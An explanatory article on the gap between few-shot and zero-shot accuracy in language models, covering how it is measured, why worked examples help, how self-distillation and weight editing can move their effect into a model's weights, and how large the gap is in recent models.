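# The gap between few-shot and zero-shot performance in language models: its meaning for capability evaluations and its closure by self-distillation

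## What do zero-shot and few-shot mean?

A zero-shot prompt gives a language model a task, sometimes with an instruction, but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt also includes some solved problems of the same kind. Models sometimes solve problems with these examples that they fail without them, and the difference in accuracy is called the few-shot gap. A tester who uses only zero-shot prompts may therefore underestimate what a model can do. Developers can also train a model on the answers it gives after seeing examples, so that it gives similar answers without them.

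A language model handles text as a string of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The starting text is called the prompt, and the answer is its continuation.

Those probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers inside its network. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one question to the next, while a prompt applies only to a single call to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function without memory. A chatbot keeps track of a conversation only because software inserts the earlier exchanges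 into each new prompt. Worked examples change the answer by changing the text that the model continues, and the next call starts without them.

Researchers call this in-context learning. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) calls the word "learning" misleading, because the examples may only specify a task that the model could already do from its training. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), deliberately leaves open whether a model picks up something new from the examples or recognises a pattern it has seen before. The "zero" in zero-shot refers only to the number of examples in the prompt, so a model that saw thousands of similar problems in training still works zero-shot if its prompt contains no examples.

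### One problem under four prompts

In an arithmetic problem adapted from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch, and then buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? The worked example can be a different problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many balls does he have now?

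| Prompt type | What the prompt contains, in order |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Apple problem; "The answer is" |
| Zero-shot with chain of thought | Apple problem; "Let's think step by step." |
| Few-shot | Tennis problem; "The answer is 11."; apple problem |
| Few-shot with chain of thought | Tennis problem; "Two cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11."; apple problem |

A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. In Wei and colleagues' example, the model wrongly answers 27 when given the plain few-shot prompt. When the tennis solution includes its working, the model also writes out working for the apples (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and gets the right answer. The model is continuing the pattern of the worked solution, as the prompt contains no instruction to reason.

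The prompts in the lower two rows are, strictly speaking, one-shot, because each contains only one example. A k-shot prompt contains k examples, and eight is common for arithmetic.

The prompt in the second row, which adds "Let's think step by step", is zero-shot by the usual definition because it contains no solved problem. This tends to confuse newcomers, since the phrase does help the model. Brown and colleagues allowed a natural-language instruction in their zero-shot condition, and van Duijn and colleagues still make the same distinction.

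However, zero-shot scores depend heavily on the wording of the instruction. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu et al., 2022) tested sixteen phrases on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model got 78.7% right with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", slightly below the 17.7% it scored with no added phrase. A zero-shot score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the instruction.

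### Where the terms come from

Before GPT-3, the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was to train it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues tested whether a much larger model could perform tasks without this extra training. They gave GPT-3 no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many as would fit in its context window (few-shot). The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 examples. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that the model had to answer without looking anything up, accuracy was 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot.

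Multi-step arithmetic stayed hard even with examples. Wei and colleagues changed the examples so that each one included its reasoning, called a chain of thought. This raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Both scores are few-shot, so the increase measures the effect of the chain of thought, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of what examples can do.

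That effect seems to depend on the model writing out its steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA, another Google model. When it printed a row of dots in place of reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K was 6.4%, compared with 6.5% for ordinary few-shot prompting and 14.3% with a chain of thought. When the reasoning came after the answer, accuracy was 6.1%. This fits the way the model generates text, since each token depends on the tokens before it and steps written after the answer cannot affect it.

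Kojima and colleagues noticed that the chain-of-thought paper had reported no zero-shot baseline, and they supplied one. Without any examples, their single sentence raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%.

### The few-shot gap

Write A_k for a model's accuracy with k worked examples in the prompt and A_0 for its accuracy with none. The few-shot gap is

G = A_k − A_0

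where both accuracies come from the same problems, scored in the same way. Kojima and colleagues ran all four prompt types on text-davinci-002, which is enough to compute it. The few-shot rows here use eight examples.

| Prompt type | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Few-shot | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot with chain of thought | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Few-shot with chain of thought | 93.0% | 48.7% |

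On GSM8K without a chain of thought, G = 15.6 − 10.4 = 5.2 percentage points. The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so adding the examples raised the number of correct answers from about 137 to about 206. This is a net gain, because adding examples can also make a model fail problems it solved without them. With a chain of thought in both the zero-shot and few-shot prompts, G = 48.7 − 40.7 = 8.0 points.

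The few-shot gap here is only 8.0 points. Subtracting the top row from the bottom one gives 48.7 − 10.4 = 38.3 points, but 30.3 of those come from the instruction to reason, which needs no examples. The same mistake on MultiArith turns a gap of 14.3 points into one of 75.3. Anyone comparing published gaps should first check that the two prompts differ only in the examples. This is especially important for strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series, for which *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found no gain in mathematics from worked examples over a zero-shot request for reasoning.

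The results in the table above were not quite "scored in the same way". In the zero-shot conditions, Kojima and colleagues used a closing phrase, "the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a number from the model. In the few-shot conditions, they searched the output for the words "The answer is", because every worked example ended that way. When they reran the zero-shot tests with the plainer phrase, the MultiArith score without a chain of thought rose from 17.7% to 22.7%. That change alone would cut the gap from 16.1 points to 11.1.

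The change was far larger on StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where the zero-shot score rose from 12.7% to 54.3%. Guessing would get about half right, so the 12.7% seems to reflect a failure to produce a readable "yes" or "no" and is very weak evidence of what the model could work out.

Some published comparisons also fail to use the same problems for both scores. GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but Brown and colleagues took the zero-shot score from their development set and the few-shot score from a separate test server. The 6.9-point difference is therefore only a rough estimate of the gap.

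G also depends on k. When text-davinci-002 used a chain of thought on GSM8K, the gap was 0.6 points with two examples and 8.0 points with eight. The gap can also be negative. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a short passage, GPT-3 got 78.9% with no examples, 78.1% with one and 79.3% with many. The order of the examples can matter too. Wei and colleagues cite a case in which reordering them changed GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% on a test of whether film reviews are positive. Because a single value of G describes one model on one benchmark with one set of examples, a careful evaluator tries several sets.

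### Worked examples and reference solutions

A worked example solves a different problem from the one the model has to answer, while a reference solution solves the same problem. For the apple problem, the solved tennis ball problem is a worked example, and the line "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9" is the reference solution. A model with this line in its prompt can copy the 9 without doing any arithmetic.

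A few-shot score is fair only if the prompt contains worked examples and not the reference solution to the question being tested. When the model can see the reference solution, high accuracy shows that it can find an answer in a text and repeat it, which is a different skill. Any resulting improvement therefore does not measure the few-shot gap. Some training methods deliberately show the model reference solutions, which is one reason to distinguish them from worked examples.

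In practice, evaluators keep them apart by taking examples from a separate pool. Brown and colleagues drew theirs at random from each benchmark's training set and tested on other problems. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them for nearly all their arithmetic benchmarks, and Kojima and colleagues reused the same eight. Some benchmarks have no separate pool. For the original Winograd set, a collection of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, Brown and colleagues drew the examples from the test set. An evaluator in that position must at least exclude each question from its own examples. Near-copies are harder to classify. A worked example that changes the apples in the apple problem to pears but keeps the same numbers is effectively a reference solution.

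Examples can also be too distant from the test problems, which is why the definition says "of the same kind". When Kojima and colleagues put commonsense multiple-choice questions, with reasoning, before MultiArith problems, the model's accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic examples. The commonsense examples gave the model no unfair help, but the resulting score badly understates how well it can do with good examples.

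### Capability, elicitation, fine-tuning and distillation

A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, even if it does not do it when simply asked. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, settings, tools or weights to get a model to show what it can do. Under-elicitation means measuring less than the model can do because the evaluator did too little elicitation. Wei and colleagues used "elicits" in their title because they think the examples bring out reasoning that a large enough model can already produce. The few-shot gap does not prove this by itself, since the score would also rise if the model had learned something new from the prompt.

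Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which changes its weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger. For example, *CRAFT Your Dataset*, by Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, describes methods that transfer a large model's skills to a small one.

In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but with different prompts. The teacher's prompt includes extra material, such as eight worked examples, while the student's contains only the problem. Training adjusts the student's weights until its output resembles the teacher's. If this succeeds, the model keeps the benefit of the examples across calls without needing them in the prompt.

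## Why can examples bring out an answer the model otherwise misses?

Whether a model can keep the benefit of worked examples after they are removed depends on how the examples helped. The model may have used them to identify which task the user meant, then applied a skill it already had, which researchers call task identification or task recognition. Or it may have learned something new from them, such as an unfamiliar rule, which is in-context learning in the strict sense. Evidence from GPT-3 and its contemporaries mostly supports task identification, though the largest of those models did some of both.

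### Examples as a way of naming the task

Ten French sentences with English translations cannot teach anyone French. If GPT-3 translates better after seeing them, its vocabulary and grammar must come from training, and the examples mostly indicate that the task is translation. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) made this argument in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* and tested it by rewriting the zero-shot prompt as "French:", the sentence to translate, and "English:". The scores below are for a version of GPT-3 with about 13 billion weights and are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

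| Prompt format | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With the simpler format, ten examples added almost nothing. But this is a single task, and more examples may still have helped. Brown and colleagues had reported a score of 38.3 for a model of this size with 64 examples, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat because of limits on OpenAI's service.

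Adding a single example to the simpler prompt made the results worse. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story and carried its meaning into the next translation.

### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) modelled task identification mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each training document follows a hidden pattern, which they call a concept. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which concept the document follows. If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" before "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads the model to predict "Polish".

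For a set of possible concepts c, the model's prediction is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt)

where the sum runs over the concepts. The first factor is how the model would answer if it were sure of the concept, and the second is how probable the concept is given the prompt. Examples can raise accuracy through the second factor alone.

Suppose a prompt has two possible readings. The intended one has a prior probability of 0.2, and each example is three times likelier under it than under the other. The model answers correctly 90% of the time under the intended reading and 10% of the time under the wrong one. The odds start at 1 to 4 and triple with each example, so after k examples the probability of the intended reading is

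P = 3^k / (3^k + 4)

and the expected accuracy is 0.9P + 0.1(1 − P).

| Examples | Probability of the intended reading | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 43% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 65% |
| 4 | 95% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 90% |

Four examples produce a few-shot gap of 60 points without changing the model's skill at the task. Accuracy levels off at 90% because examples of this kind cannot improve the answers the model gives once it has the intended reading. An instruction nine times more likely under the intended reading than under the wrong one would raise accuracy as much as two examples, which may be why rewording the prompt helped GPT-3 translate. A first example that fit the wrong reading three times better would lower accuracy from 26% to 16%.

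Real prompts are messier, because a list of unrelated examples is unlike most training text. Xie and colleagues proved that, in their setting, predictions still approach the best possible as more examples are added, provided each example gives more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples take away. Longer examples help, and both the questions and the answers provide evidence.

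They then trained small models on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but it stayed flat when the training text had only one concept. The models failed when the prompts followed concepts absent from training. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Task identification would produce all these results, but the training text was designed to fit the theory, so the experiment cannot show that large language models work the same way.

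### Removing information from the examples

A more direct test is to spoil the examples and see whether they still help. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave models 16 examples with randomly chosen labels, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". It tested six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using two ways of computing the answer. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every case, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models still did much better than with no examples.

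Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example questions with random sentences from unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Showing only the questions or only the labels removed most of the benefit. A film review followed by "negative" seems to point to sentiment classification even when the label is wrong, which fits the Bayesian account well.

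There are some large exceptions to these averages. With the open model GPT-J, random labels lowered the score on a dataset of financial news by nearly 14 points. The tests also left out tasks where the model writes a longer answer. For chain-of-thought examples, Min and colleagues cite later work in which reasoning taken from a different problem hurt performance badly, while wrong equations hurt it less than expected.

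If correct labels matter so little, researchers should be able to do without labelled data. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) searched a large collection of ordinary text for sentences similar to the test question, took the sentence next to each match, and gave it a random label. Over nine classification datasets, GPT-J averaged 57.8% with no examples, 66.5% with these pseudo-examples, and 69.4% with real labelled ones. The pseudo-examples therefore closed about three quarters of the gap without labelled data.

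The neighbouring sentence was used because the model tended to copy labels from very close matches. When the prompt contained the test question itself with a wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 73.9% of the time. So examples can also work through copying, which has little to do with identifying a task.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-ICL*, had the model write its own examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 read a test question, invented three similar ones, answered each zero-shot, and then answered the original with those questions and answers in its prompt. On 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.9%, compared with 55.5% with three real examples. The self-written examples closed about two thirds of a small gap, using only the question and the task description. Two other models gained less, 1.1 and 1.2 points.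 On one task about ordering events in time, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 35.6%, and real examples lowered it almost as much, to 39.2%.

### Evidence that models also learn from the prompt

Random labels show how far a model can get by recognising the task. To measure what it learns from the examples, a researcher needs labels whose meaning the model cannot know in advance. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary numbers, removed all instructions, and changed which number stood for which label in every prompt. A model could then do well only by working out from the examples which number went with which kind of text.

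One study compared random labels, correct labels, and arbitrary codes standing in for the correct labels on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for the smallest models and hardly changed with model size or more examples. With arbitrary codes, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply as models grew and saw more examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples with codes to match their accuracy with correct labels, which is hard to explain if the models were only recognizing a familiar task.

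Still, the models learned only a modest amount. They could already tell a good review from a bad one, so the examples only had to supply the code. They improved more slowly on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues also concede that matching a code to familiar categories might be "an advanced form" of task recognition, so the two accounts are not sharply distinct.

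Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is correlated with worse use of examples.

### What examples change inside the network

A language model's network is a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes from one layer to the next, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers can record these numbers at the last token of a prompt, once with examples and once without, and subtract one set from the other. The average difference over many questions is called a task vector or function vector.

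Groups led by Roee Hendel (2023) and Eric Todd (2024) found that this difference is nearly the same whatever the question. According to the summary in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), adding it at one layer of a zero-shot run reproduces much of the effect of the examples. A single fixed vector cannot hold the details of many answers, so this one seems to encode which task to do. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes both examples and added vectors with one Bayesian model.

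Other research compares the effect of examples with that of changing the model's weights. A typical block of the network has an attention layer, which gathers information from earlier tokens, followed by a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Examples can therefore affect the MLP only by changing the attention layer's output. If that output is a without examples and a + δ with them, the MLP's first step, multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, gives W(a + δ) when examples are present.

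Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the same result comes from leaving out the examples and changing the weights by

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², multiplying a by W + ΔW gives Wa + Wδ, exactly as if the examples were in the prompt. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row, and it is the smallest change that works for that token.

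The weight change is also specific to that token. For example, if W leaves its input unchanged, with a = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1), the formula gives a ΔW whose only non-zero entry is 0.5. Adding it to W changes the output for (2, 0) to (2, 1), as required. But the same ΔW has no effect on another token with a = (0, 2). A permanent edit would have to be a single change that works for every question.

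The equivalence holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence of learning either. Dherin and colleagues do show that, in a simplified network with specially chosen weights, the change equals one step of gradient descent (the standard training method) on the examples. So a network could learn from its prompt this way, but this result doesn't show whether language models do.

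A later paper, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), extends this result to any token and any block in a more realistic architecture. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) look for one fixed patch that best approximates the separate changes for a sample of tokens. When Skianis and Likas averaged the changes over 16 questions, the edited model got only 13% right on tasks where prompting with examples gave 89%, though they warn that better tuning might have helped.

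### Writing the effect of examples into the weights

In their November 2026 paper, Skianis and Likas had frontier models edit the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million of them. This kind of editing is known as weight-space programming. Each editor received 16 solved examples of a task and the exact format of the test prompt. Working in a Python session, it could read and overwrite any weight and run the small model up to 50 times, but it could not use gradient-based training.

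The six tasks were giving antonyms, naming capitals, forming the past tense, translating English words into French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. The unedited model scored 0.3% on average with no examples, 85.1% with 8, and 89.3% with 16. The edited models had no examples in their prompts.

| Editor | Runs finished | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
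| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Skianis and Likas varied the number of examples and judged that the edited models with no examples matched the unedited model with about eight. The gains from examples and edits did not simply add together, as putting one example in the prompt lowered every edited model's score by 5 to 18 points. Four gradient-based training methods, including context distillation, reached 86.5% to 88.2% from the same 16 examples.

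The starting score of 0.3% is weak evidence of what the small model could do. Its prompt was only "Input:", a word or number, and "Output:", which gives no hint that the user wants an antonym or a capital. The model usually copied the input. Skianis and Likas did not test a zero-shot prompt that named the task in words, so we don't know how much of the gap a one-sentence instruction would have closed.

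The edits suggest that much of the gap came from the model failing to identify the task without examples. Nobody had told the editors about task vectors, yet adding one was their main strategy in 89 of 138 runs. The most compact edits made an MLP unit respond to the prompt format by adding the vector. The median Fable 5.1 edit changed 8,512 weights, or 0.002% of the model.

A fixed vector was not enough for every task, however. A simple script that inserted one scored 84% on antonyms and 90% on capitals, but only 38% on translation, 1% on doubling and 0% on adding seven. The editors succeeded on arithmetic by changing strategy when the vector failed. Gradient training of a rank-one change to a single matrix also reached 99% on doubling and 86% on adding seven, so a small edit can still capture the effect of these examples.

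The edits depended on the prompt's wording much more than examples did. When the prompt used "Q:" and "A:" instead, accuracy after Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with 16 examples still scored 89%. When GPT-6 Astra's instructions listed four wordings, its edits did much better on those four, with an average accuracy of 78%, but accuracy was only 21% on five other wordings.

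In about half of the 69 runs that Skianis and Likas checked, the editor also added solved examples from its own knowledge. When a rule forbade this, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%. GPT-6 Astra's score on adding seven dropped from 100% to 55%, which suggests that some of the original success came from the editor's knowledge of arithmetic rather than the 16 examples.

The unedited Qwen2.5-7B, the larger model, counted the letters in a word correctly 85.7% of the time when given 16 examples. Gemini 4 Argon raised the zero-shot score to 100% by working out the length of every token in the vocabulary and writing a table of these lengths into the model's weights. The resulting internal change bore almost no resemblance to the one that examples produce (their cosine similarity was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction), so the edit had installed a different method.

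On grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 40.8% with the bare prompt, 59.0% with "Let's think step by step" and 67.4% with 16 worked solutions. After editing, it scored 59.1% with the bare prompt, and adding the phrase brought no further gain. The edits seem to have made step-by-step reasoning the default, which recovered 69% of the gap between the bare prompt and the worked solutions. The unedited model with worked solutions was still 8.3 points more accurate. These results come from four runs and 200 test problems.

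### Which gaps can move into the weights?

If examples only identify the task, training should be able to close the whole gap, because the missing information is the same for every question. In the Bayesian example, training would have to raise the probability of the intended reading from 0.2 to nearly 1. Zero-shot accuracy would then rise from 26% to about 90% and stop there.

The bare prompt must still contain some cue to the task. Questions about antonyms and capitals looked alike in Skianis and Likas's format, and most of their compact edits responded only to the format. Gemini 4 Argon edited a model for antonyms and later, without being told of that edit, edited the same model for capitals. Antonym accuracy then fell from 90.5% to zero, even though the first edit was still intact in the weights.

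When examples supply new information, self-distillation can store it in the model's weights only if it stays the same across prompts. The weights can store a code in which 0 always means "positive", but not the codes in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which changed with every prompt, so the model could only guess without examples. The same limit applies to gains from copying the answer to a similar example, since a different question needs a different example.

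A skill that the model lacks under every prompt is not part of the few-shot gap. A change to the weights can also add accuracy that the examples did not provide. After the letter-counting edit, the model's zero-shot score was 14.3 points higher than its 16-example score before the edit, and those extra points came from the editor's method.

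## How large is the gap in current models?

On school mathematics, recent open models do about as well without worked examples as with them, provided the prompt asks for reasoning and the scoring script extracts the answers correctly. Older and weaker models still gain from examples, while models trained to reason at length sometimes do worse with them. Examples can still raise scores a good deal on classification tasks whose categories have unclear boundaries, and possibly on specialist data and in tests that forbid visible reasoning. This roughly fits the idea that examples mostly identify the task, since a plain instruction now does that for most school problems. This comparison excludes results from prompts that contain a reference solution, including one result on tool use.

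### Mathematics in open models

In June 2025, Cheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt on a wide range of open models trained to follow instructions. They tested the Qwen2.5 series, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, LLaMA 3 models from 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral-8B ("8B" means 8 billion weights). For comparison, they also tested two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. The problems came from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of 5,000 high-school competition problems.

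Every prompt, with or without examples, asked the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around its contents. The prompts therefore differed only in the examples.

Much of the initially measured gap between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K came from the scoring script. Cheng and colleagues found consistently higher accuracy with the eight examples that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 than with none. But OpenCompass, the evaluation software they used, takes the last number in the output as the model's answer, even if the model put a different number in the answer box.

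The cafeteria problem, whose answer is 9, shows what can go wrong. Both of these invented answers are correct.

| Prompt | How the model's answer ends | Last number | Number in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "The cafeteria now has `\boxed{9}` apples, including the 6 it just bought." | 6 (marked wrong) | 9 (marked right) |
| Few-shot | "So the answer is `\boxed{9}`." | 9 (marked right) | 9 (marked right) |

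The few-shot answer copies the closing phrase of the worked examples, which puts the number where the script looks for it. Cheng and colleagues report a case in which a model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the script recorded 12.

Scoring errors like this can produce a gap even when the model solves just as many problems zero-shot as few-shot. Suppose it solves 90% under both prompts, but one in ten of its correct zero-shot answers ends with some other number. The script would then report 81% zero-shot and 90% few-shot, a gap of 9 points.

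When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the boxed answer, zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K rose above all the few-shot scores. That comparison slightly favored zero-shot prompting, because they corrected only the zero-shot scores and a few-shot answer can also end with a stray number. Their later experiments corrected both, so they are better evidence.

Before that, they used the old script to find out which parts of an example mattered. They replaced the example questions with "xxx", then the worked solutions as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each step until it was back at the uncorrected zero-shot level. The closing phrase alone still helped, although it contains no mathematics. Because this test used the old script, it cannot distinguish better reasoning from answers that are easier for the script to read.

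### Would better examples help?

Because the eight standard examples might have been a poor choice, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of picking examples from the training data, such as choosing at random, taking the problems most similar to the test question, or favouring solutions with many steps. With corrected scoring throughout, few-shot accuracy was similar to or lower than zero-shot accuracy for most of the stronger models.

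Changing the number of examples made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. The few few-shot settings that beat zero-shot on GSM8K did so by around 0.2 points, or two or three problems out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly every few-shot setting did worse than zero-shot.

Even when the gap is close to zero, adding examples can change which problems a model solves. LLaMA3.1-8B failed 92 GSM8K problems only when it had no examples and another 91 only when it had eight. The totals differ by one problem, but the results differ on 183. Rewording the prompt might have changed a similar number of results, so this is weak evidence that the examples taught the model anything.

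Another possibility is that the standard examples were too easy for strong models. Cheng and colleagues replaced their solutions with ones written by two more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The R1 solutions were long and included rereading the question and checking the arithmetic. The new examples generally worked better than the standard eight, and six from Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH. In most settings, however, the new examples brought little or no gain over zero-shot.

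Cheng and colleagues then damaged the solutions in the examples but left the questions intact. They replaced half or all of the words with "XXX", or shuffled them. Accuracy barely changed in most settings, and the 72-billion-weight model sometimes did slightly better with half of each solution missing. They conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the examples little attention, meaning that the network drew little information from them while writing its answer.

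The word "largely" matters because the same paper found that examples also changed which problems Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, so they must have had some effect. The damage tests show more directly that the model did not need the content of the solutions.

LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B still improved significantly with examples after the scoring correction, so for them the gap was real. Size alone does not explain this, because the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples despite being less than a quarter the size of Qwen-7B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already absorbed step-by-step reasoning from their training data, but they did not test this.

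The boundary is also less clear than these results suggest. In Skianis and Likas's test, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 8.4 points higher when given worked solutions than when asked to reason step by step. However, they used a different instruction, more examples and a small test set, any of which could explain the disagreement with the results above.

### Why examples can hurt reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was an early reasoning model, one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warned in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". They recommended describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, but gave no figures with this advice.

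They did not explain the effect either, but a plausible reason is that worked examples show a model how long its answer should be as well as what kind of answer to give. If the examples have three-line solutions, a model that would normally try an approach, check it and start again may write only three lines too. Guo and colleagues make a related point about training on human solutions, which often leave out reflection and checking.

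Examples that show only final answers should hurt performance even more. *DeepSEA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for Southeast Asia, compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing three such examples. The examples made performance notably worse on mathematics and science, but improved it for most models on question answering and summarisation. The paper suggests that the answer-only examples may have discouraged the models from writing out their reasoning. If so, most of the loss on mathematics came from skipping the chain of thought, and examples with full solutions might not have caused it.

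Another benchmark, *Absurd World* (2026), tests reasoning about absurd versions of the real world. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules of the imaginary world. Because its zero-shot score was already perfect, this test could not have shown a benefit from examples.

The harm extended to non-reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, and Gemma-2-27B got 7% right with examples under the same rules. Qwen2.5-72B, however, scored at least 97% with examples under every set of rules. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, although the test is newer.

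*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), however, argues that reasoning models still benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. In some cases, this prompting cut excessive reflection, where a model keeps going back over its own work, by about 90%. One worked example consistently gave better results than several. Advice to avoid all examples may therefore be too broad, especially for a model that tends to overthink.

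*TransMode-LLM* (2026) tested few-shot prompting on a specialist task, predicting which mode of transport a traveller will choose. Examples helped in most cases, usually with only one to five in the prompt, but highly capable reasoning models did not always gain. The study tried between one and ten examples and compared the best result with zero-shot. Picking the best of several scores favours few-shot prompting, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too large. The same bias makes the cases with no gain more convincing.

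### Where examples still help

The gap may well be large for sarcasm detection, because people disagree about what counts as sarcasm. A few labelled posts give the model some idea of what the people who made the dataset counted as sarcastic, which an instruction to label sarcastic posts leaves vague.

*TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared zero-shot prompts to prompts with four examples on several text classification datasets. The Qwen3-8B scores below are calculated from the gains the paper reports in points and percentages.

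| Dataset and prompt type | Zero-shot | Four examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2018, direct answer | 44.0 | 60.6 | +16.6 |
| SemEval-2018, chain of thought | 66.1 | 78.2 | +12.1 |
| iSarcasmEval, direct answer | 32.0 | 42.3 | +10.3 |
| iSarcasmEval, chain of thought | 53.0 | 63.1 | +10.1 |

Asking for a chain of thought raised the scores more than the examples did, but the examples still added at least 10 points on top of that. In the mathematics results, by contrast, the examples added almost nothing once the prompt asked for reasoning. Larger models gained much less from examples, though even Qwen3-8B lost about 4% on TREC-QC, another of the datasets, when it had to answer directly.

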